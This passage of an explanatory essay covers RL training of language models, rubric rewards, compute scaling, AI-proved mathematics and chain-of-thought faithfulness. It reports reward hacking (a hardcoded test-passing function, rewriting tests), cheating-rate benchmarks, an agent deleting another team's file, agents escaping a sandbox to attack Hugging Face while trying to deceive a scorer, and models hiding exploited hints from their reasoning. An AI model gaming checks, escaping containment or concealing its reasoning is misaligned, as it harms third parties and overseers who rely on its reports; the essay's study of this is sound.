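Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of the DAPO problems was enough.
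- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those answers fixed. Scores were about as good and training was much more stable.
- They used only the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes and roughly matched a model trained on the whole collection with true answers.

Fixed votes based on the untrained model's answers worked about as well, which suggests that the model's improving judgment contributed little. Some of the early gain may not depend on the votes being right, since random rewards also raised this Qwen model's score on MATH-500. Majority voting is therefore useful for drawing out what a model can already do, but it is a poor basis for open-ended improvement.

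### Rubrics for open-ended work

Essays and medical advice rarely have a single right answer to vote on, so one option is to train a grader on preferences. For R1's last stage, Guo and colleagues collected 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the grader would not learn to favor long ones. Despite these precautions, the grader was not safe to use in long training runs.

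In 2025, researchers began to replace a single overall judgment with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed this as a way to extend RL beyond subjects with checkable answers. Work cited in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics or related rewards to train models to follow instructions, write research reports and act as AI "co-scientists".

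HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, illustrates the scoring. Some criteria add points for useful content and others subtract points for harmful content:

score = (points earned − penalties) / (all points available for useful content)

A rubric might give 10 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care and 5 for asking about other medicines, and subtract 8 for suggesting a dangerous dose. An answer that recommends urgent care but also suggests the dose would score (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. Without the dose, it would score 67%.

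*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each penalty into points for leaving the harmful content out. In the same example, the first answer now scores 10/23, or 43%, and the second 18/23, or 78%. An empty answer's score rises from 0% to 35%. The paper reports higher scores throughout under this rule because the model already avoids most of the harmful content. Percentages from two rubric systems may therefore not be comparable, even when the criteria are the same.

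The main result concerns the gap between a model's training reward and a separate reference score. In the paper's own medical rubrics, 90.2% of the criteria reward including something and 8.6% reward leaving something out, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. The same signs of reward hacking appeared with both, but they were weaker with HealthBench, which the paper links to its better balance. That makes sense, because a model can meet the inclusion criteria by adding more of everything, and only the omission criteria penalize the excess.

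This is evidence that a rubric's design affects how easily a model can exploit it, though the two sets may also differ in other ways. It would help if outsiders could check how often graders are wrong. They can't do this for *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), which uses the structure of rubrics to guide RL, because it includes tables of results and proofs but not the grader's judgments of individual responses.

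### Reward hacking in code

Programming tests can look as objective as a proof checker, but they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier tries n = 1, 5 and 10. This invented solution passes:

```
def fib(n):
    return {1: 1, 5: 5, 10: 55}[n]
```

The function looks up the answers for the three tested inputs and fails on all others. An agent with access to the test files could even rewrite the tests.

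RL can spread such a trick quickly. Suppose honest attempts pass 25% of the time, the trick always passes, and 1% of attempts use it. If each round trains the model to reproduce its passing attempts in proportion to their frequency, and honest attempts don't improve, the odds of using the trick quadruple each round. After five rounds, about 91% of attempts use it. Patel's Believer expected this process to make rare successes common, and it works equally well for rare ways of cheating.

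In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often finished models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the wider results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
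| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models. The low scores show that developers can greatly reduce cheating in tests like these, but not how much cheating occurred during training or whether RL caused the cheating that remains.

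Cheating can also have consequences outside a test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In August, Anthropic published research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

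Counting how often models cheat is also a grading problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for actions outside a task's permitted scope, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case its tool found, but also warns that the tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method is reliable for the planted loopholes but can't count the use of any others.

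### Skills without gradable practice

The strongest objection to this approach is that much of the most valuable work offers nothing like these exercises. A lawyer's advice, a company's strategy or a scientist's choice of question may take years to prove right or wrong, and luck affects the outcome. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same problem, but nobody can launch the same company 16 times under identical conditions. Guo and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that reliable rewards are hard to build even for writing and that scaling up RL on such tasks remains an open challenge.

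The lack of graders for open-ended tasks would matter less if skill at checkable problems carried over well to them. R1's development offers only limited evidence that it does, since RL on reasoning problems improved the model's open-ended responses only slightly.

Developers can now grade more kinds of answers well enough to use them in RL. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they were too hard to check. Within a year of releasing that model, it had trained a verifier good enough to support gold-medal performance on proofs written in ordinary language. Rubrics extend RL to medical answers, which no answer key could cover. Neither grader is perfect, but both can be useful if developers keep checking them against better evidence and stop training when the two diverge.

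This reply works best where experts can look at a piece of work and agree on its faults. DeepSeek's verifier began with mathematicians' scores, and a rubric can reward only the qualities its writer thought to include. The reply is much weaker where experts disagree, or where they can't recognize good work until its results arrive. A model could practise writing business plans to satisfy a rubric, but the score would measure how well each plan matches current ideas of a good plan, and the most valuable plans may depart from those ideas.

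## Measurements of what practice and thinking time cost

Practice can require too much computing to be practical, even when a good grader exists. Patel's Skeptic predicted that it would. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much a given amount of practice improves a model, and how that compares with letting the model think for longer.

### How much information a score carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong score carries on average this many bits:

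H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 |

At a success rate of 1 in 100, where Patel's Believer would start, a model needs about 12 attempts to get one bit of information. A success provides 6.6 bits, but the other 99 attempts provide very little because failure was expected.

Pretraining gives feedback on every token. If a model gave the true next token a probability of 25%, seeing that token supplies 2 bits of information, so 10,000 such tokens supply 20,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of the same length that is graded only right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and the model has to write the attempt first. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford, estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining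 from the same amount of computing.

Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and AJ point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a model may write anywhere from a few to hundreds of answers per question. Tasks that involve operating a computer often last several hours, and a model graded only on the outcome gets one score at the end.

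People usually reply that some bits are far more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining text is about details such as an author's choice of synonym or someone's street number, while a score shows whether the model's own method worked. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its accuracy scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. At 2 bits per token, its pretraining text would have supplied over five million times as much information. Its AIME score still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

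RL could achieve so much with so few bits only because pretraining had already supplied nearly everything else. This fits the finding that a base model and its RL-trained version differ on the most likely token at only about one position in 25. The low information rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful RL is, though it explains why RL is so inefficient at teaching a model something entirely new.

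### Curves that level off

The largest public study of RL's returns used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. They tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection and found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

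R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

R₀ is the success rate at the start and R_C is the rate after an amount of computing C. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In their best recipe, which they call ScaleRL, A was 0.61 and B was about 2. If such a model started at 20% (an invented figure), it would progress like this:

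| Computing, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 80% | 53% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 8 | 98% | 60% |

Each row costs twice as much as the one above it. The last doubling adds less than two points.

The curve is useful for forecasting. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They don't claim it holds everywhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that their reliability depends on the subject and the mixture of training problems. A run that stops in the middle of the S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a steady trend is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

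The ceiling belongs to a particular set-up, and several changes raised it:

- **Numerical precision.** The software that writes the attempts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio ρ in GRPO's formula. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- **The training formula.** Two newer ways of limiting each update gave much higher ceilings than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.
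- **Longer attempts.** Raising the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score.
- **Larger batches.** These also looked worse early on and better later.
- **A larger model.** Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, overtook the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the RL computing.

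Other choices, such as how to rescale the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The distinction is only approximate. The paper's summary puts the choice of practice problems in this group, but one of its experiments found a higher ceiling when the software permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. When Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved, even for ingredients that had made a large difference on their own. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a difference that small between recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

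These results are evidence against a fixed limit on what RL can add. They also mean that a developer can waste an enormous amount of compute on a recipe that looked good in a short trial.

### Practice compared with thinking time

In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's two o1 curves to estimate how much RL it takes to match the benefit of longer thinking. The curves' compute axes have no numbers, but Ord judged that each spans a factor of about 100. Over that range, more thinking raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. At the RL curve's slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL.

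Since the RL curve is about half as steep, multiplying RL by R does as much good as multiplying thinking by

√R

Ten times more RL therefore helps about as much as three times more thinking tokens, and 10,000 times more RL helps as much as 100 times more tokens. Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI's launch of o3 included a curve that rose from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. But Ord inferred that tenfold increase, so the GPT-5 comparison isn't an independent check.

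Tripling the thinking triples the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for training once. RL was therefore a bargain while it was a small part of the training bill. This is how a tenfold increase affects the total cost of training:

| RL computing beforehand, as a share of pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.3 times |
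| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord concluded that the gains RL could produce with little compute were nearly exhausted. He estimated that an improvement equal to one GPT generation, which used to take 100 times more pretraining, would take a million times more RL. That figure assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more thinking. Jones's result in Hex implies that it is worth about 225 times more, which would lower the RL needed to about 50,000 times more. Neither increase is practical, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the tradeoff between training and thinking, which nobody has measured well in language models.

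A more serious weakness is the narrow evidence, which comes from one company's reasoning models over about a year, largely from one mathematics competition, and partly from unlabelled charts. Khatri and colleagues found that both the ceiling and the steepness of the curve change with the training recipe, so the slope from o1's training may not apply to a model with better algorithms or more varied problems. Ord's rule is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.

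### RL's share of the computing

Estimates of how much RL is used relative to pretraining range from a few percent to more than the pretraining itself. Khatri and colleagues put the computing for R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of that for its pretraining. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that AI companies still spent little on RL compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computing for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Patel that companies were spending more on RL than on pretraining, but gave his source as "what people say on Twitter".

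The clearest disclosure from 2026 is of total training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that this includes RL. One reply notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

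The total training compute sets an upper limit on the compute used for RL, though RL's share is unknown. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so R1-Zero's RL took about 10²³. Even if a Claude model had used all its training compute for RL, that would be less than 1,000 times as much as R1-Zero used. By Ord's rule, an increase of that size would be equivalent to about 30 times more thinking.

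### Gains without more pretraining

Anthropic and OpenAI also published data that help to separate the two stages. Their measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a base model predicts text or code it has not seen and which RL doesn't affect. If two models have the same loss but one is much more capable, the difference must come from what happened after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give these scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

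| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |

Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of it must come from thinking time, since o3 writes a long chain of thought before answering and GPT-4o doesn't. The scores also come from tests run under different conditions. Still, a company that had relied on pretraining alone would have built something like GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored 12 points below o3.

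In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) instead describes the other methods of building AI as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. The table is compatible with that view, but it shows that harnessing can help more than a better base model.

OpenAI's figures also support Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled, though it later began to improve again. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's pretraining from almost three years earlier, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and reasoning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss and found that it fell by 0.022 a year until February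 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that there are few test data, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability did not show a matching acceleration. If the acceleration is real, it helps RL as well, because the experiment with the larger model suggests that a better starting model gains more from the same practice.

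Companies have also needed less computing for a given result. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods instead of more computing, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that it accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. As a small example, the precision fix in Khatri and colleagues' study raised the ceiling by nine points without a larger budget. Computing still matters because researchers need it to find better methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

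Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author argues that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because each company began large-scale RL on reasoning at that time. Both have kept roughly the same faster pace so far. This doesn't refute Ord's argument, which was about the gains from more computing when methods stay constant, but methods have changed.

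### How much practice people need

People need far fewer attempts than language models do. The students in Koedinger's data needed about seven per skill. Cheng and colleagues' training runs lasted only 200 steps, but each step had 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 1.6 million attempts per run. Someone who tried a problem every ten minutes for eight hours a day would need more than 90 years to make as many.

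The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the students were each learning one narrow skill after a lesson on it, while the model was practising competition mathematics in general. Models can also attempt the same problem more than once, so they need fewer problems than attempts. Patel and AJ report that one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen3 used fewer than 4,000 problems. Each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and finding such problems takes a great deal of computing. A later stage covered more than 20 subjects, but Alibaba did not disclose how many problems that stage used. Patel and AJ conclude that RL can work with little data but uses computing inefficiently.

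A student who fails can read the solution and find the faulty step, which gives much more than one bit of information. Sutskever sees a deeper difference in the ability to generalize, which he called "inadequate" in language models. He suggested that RL or badly chosen data might explain why they do so well on tests but fail at practical work. He also said that RL yields relatively little learning for the computing it uses.

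Cheng and colleagues' results give his view some support. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. A person who studies mathematics seldom becomes worse at unrelated work. Both models were fairly small, however, and the same study found that imitating worked solutions usually damaged other skills more than RL did.

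### The Skeptic's nine orders of magnitude

The Skeptic estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need a billion times more computing than the largest models of 2023. Outside estimates put those models at a few times 10²⁵ operations, so the predicted requirement is above 10³⁴. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, under ten times the 2023 level. Yet Radar Digital reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already used AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems, the kind of work published in scientific papers. The estimate was too high by many orders of magnitude.

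The forecast failed because it extended the pretraining curve and left out most of what developers did next. They trained models on problems with checkable answers, let them think for longer and found better algorithms. Nobody has tested whether pretraining alone, with the methods of 2023, would have needed a billion times more computing.

The objection is still strong for work where attempts are long and success is rare. If a project takes a month and a model succeeds once in 100 tries, right-or-wrong scores would supply about one bit of information per year of work. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait without reducing the total cost.

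## What finished reasoning models do, and whether their written reasoning matters

In 2026, AI models settled several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Developers have said much more about what the models proved than about their training, so the results are better evidence of what finished models can do than of what RL contributed.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Rescaling the grid in a clever way gives

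n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The exponent creeps down toward 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. It showed that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin found that δ can be 0.014, which is tiny but never shrinks.

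OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it software to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that one person ran the model, two others checked the proof, and the paper lists OpenAI as its only author. OpenAI also published an abridged chain of thought and measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of thinking time. The announcement doesn't mention RL or report any attempts by a base model.

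The proof uses advanced tools from algebraic number theory that specialists knew well but had not expected to matter for a question about points in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new." Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who helped write a companion paper, says in the same article that AI models can also work for longer on treacherous approaches without getting overwhelmed.

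### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that no two inputs, however far apart, could then give the same output. Here is the counterexample from July 2026:

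F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C)

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it maps (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, C is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

The map is easy to check but very hard to find. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, counts 1,299 equations that would have to hold at once and only 120 adjustable numbers in a typical polynomial of this size, and concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians have since found a more natural explanation. A cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, and these correspond to three inputs that the map sends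 to the same output.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This credit does not establish how many attempts the model needed or how much of its skill came from RL.

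### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a simple known set, lie on a single line. It implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove it, but Anthropic reports that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

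On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of a generalized version of the full Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

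No readable version of the Riemann hypothesis proof exists yet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, which seems to draw on the full power of several modern theories.

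Other results needed far less guidance. OpenAI published several hundred in October, and most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

### What the results imply about RL

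These results show that reasoning models can do more than repeat solutions they have read, since nobody had written these solutions down. Yue and colleagues made a different claim, that a base model given enough attempts can solve whatever its RL-trained version can. Testing that would mean running the base model thousands of times on the same problems, which outsiders cannot do because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models private.

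A single success such as the Jacobian map settles little about what RL adds. Anyone can check a proposed map in minutes, so if a base model produced this one once in a million attempts, a large enough search would find it. RL would then have added nothing on the coverage measure, even if it made the discovery practical.

The Riemann proof is much too long to have come out correct by luck. A model that made only one mistake per million lines would have about a 4 in 100 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row. Lean must therefore have helped a great deal by rejecting faulty steps so that Claude could fix them, while a mathematician chose the direction. The proof is strong evidence of what a model, a checker and an expert can do together, but it doesn't show how much RL contributed.

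Bubeck's description of the unit distance proof agrees with the controlled experiments, in which RL taught models to combine steps they already knew. If that description is right, models may be able to produce a great deal of new mathematics without new kinds of steps.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A correct result can come with a written argument that did not produce it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. The paper found that the Lean proof accompanying the solution does not correspond to the written proof published with it. A model's chain of thought could likewise be only loosely related to its answer.

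Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain of thought short after each token and makes the model answer immediately:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the chain. p_k is the probability the model assigns to its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability it assigns after all T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart p_k and p_T are. In bits, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0% and the other 100%.

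Suppose a chain has 100 tokens, and the probability of the answer jumps from 10% to 90% at some point. Each token before the jump counts as a difference of 0.53. A jump after 80 tokens gives a CIR of about 0.42, a jump after 10 tokens gives about 0.05, and no jump gives 0. A low score can mean that the model had settled on its answer before it started writing, or that it worked the answer out quickly and spent the rest of the chain checking.

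The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outsider could follow the chain. Software deletes the answer from the chain, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once from the chain alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, using GRPO and a reward for the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

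To check whether the model was using the chain in some way that these measures missed, Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. The copies that reasoned ended up scoring about five points lower than the direct-answer copies on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points higher on the other tasks. So in many of these puzzles, RL improved the answers without the model making any real use of its reasoning.

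The same training had the opposite effect on the hardest level of the MATH problems. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. This is consistent with RL strengthening reasoning mainly where a model needs it. The models had at most 7 billion weights and could write only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the puzzle results are weak evidence about how a frontier model uses hours of thinking. Ward and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on questions that take a person only about three minutes. A model with that limit is very unlikely to have disproved Erdős's conjecture before it began to write.

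### Making the reasoning count

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to have the model imitate worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RL. They tried it on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, and left the final answers out of the imitation stage:

| Examples imitated before RL | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
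| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. The model evidently lacked a useful way to reason about these tasks, and RL had not found one.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

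reward = score for the answer + CIR (or SR)

Rewarding either measure generally raised both. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and still found an improvement. The extra reward is useful for people who want to check a model's work, but final accuracy stayed about the same.

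### Whether models report what influenced them

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. RL on difficult problems at first made a model mention hints more often, but the improvement soon levelled off.

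The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. This is a serious problem for catching reward hacking by reading the reasoning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found milder results. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate question, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of rationalization on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking showed it on only 0.04%.

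The two tests differ because a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but usually needs to work through some steps to compare two quantities properly. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), from OpenAI, supports this explanation. It found that longer chains of thought generally make a model's behavior easier to monitor, and that RL at the scale of that time did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy about steps the model needs to write out to reach the answer than about influences, such as hints, that need no working out.

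### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down on problems beyond a certain complexity. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

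2ⁿ − 1 moves

or 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which scores fell to zero, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

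Critics replied that the test had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that a full list of moves for a large tower exceeds the models' output limits, and that some models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models solved the 15-disk version. He also noted that another puzzle, which involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat used in the test. Apple had counted the models' failures on these unsolvable versions as errors.

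Both objections are right, but they don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely solved the 8-disk tower, whose 255 moves fit easily within its limit. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Small slips account for some of this. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would complete 255 moves in only about 8% of attempts, even if it was following the right procedure. The river failure needs another explanation, possibly that the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in pretraining text.

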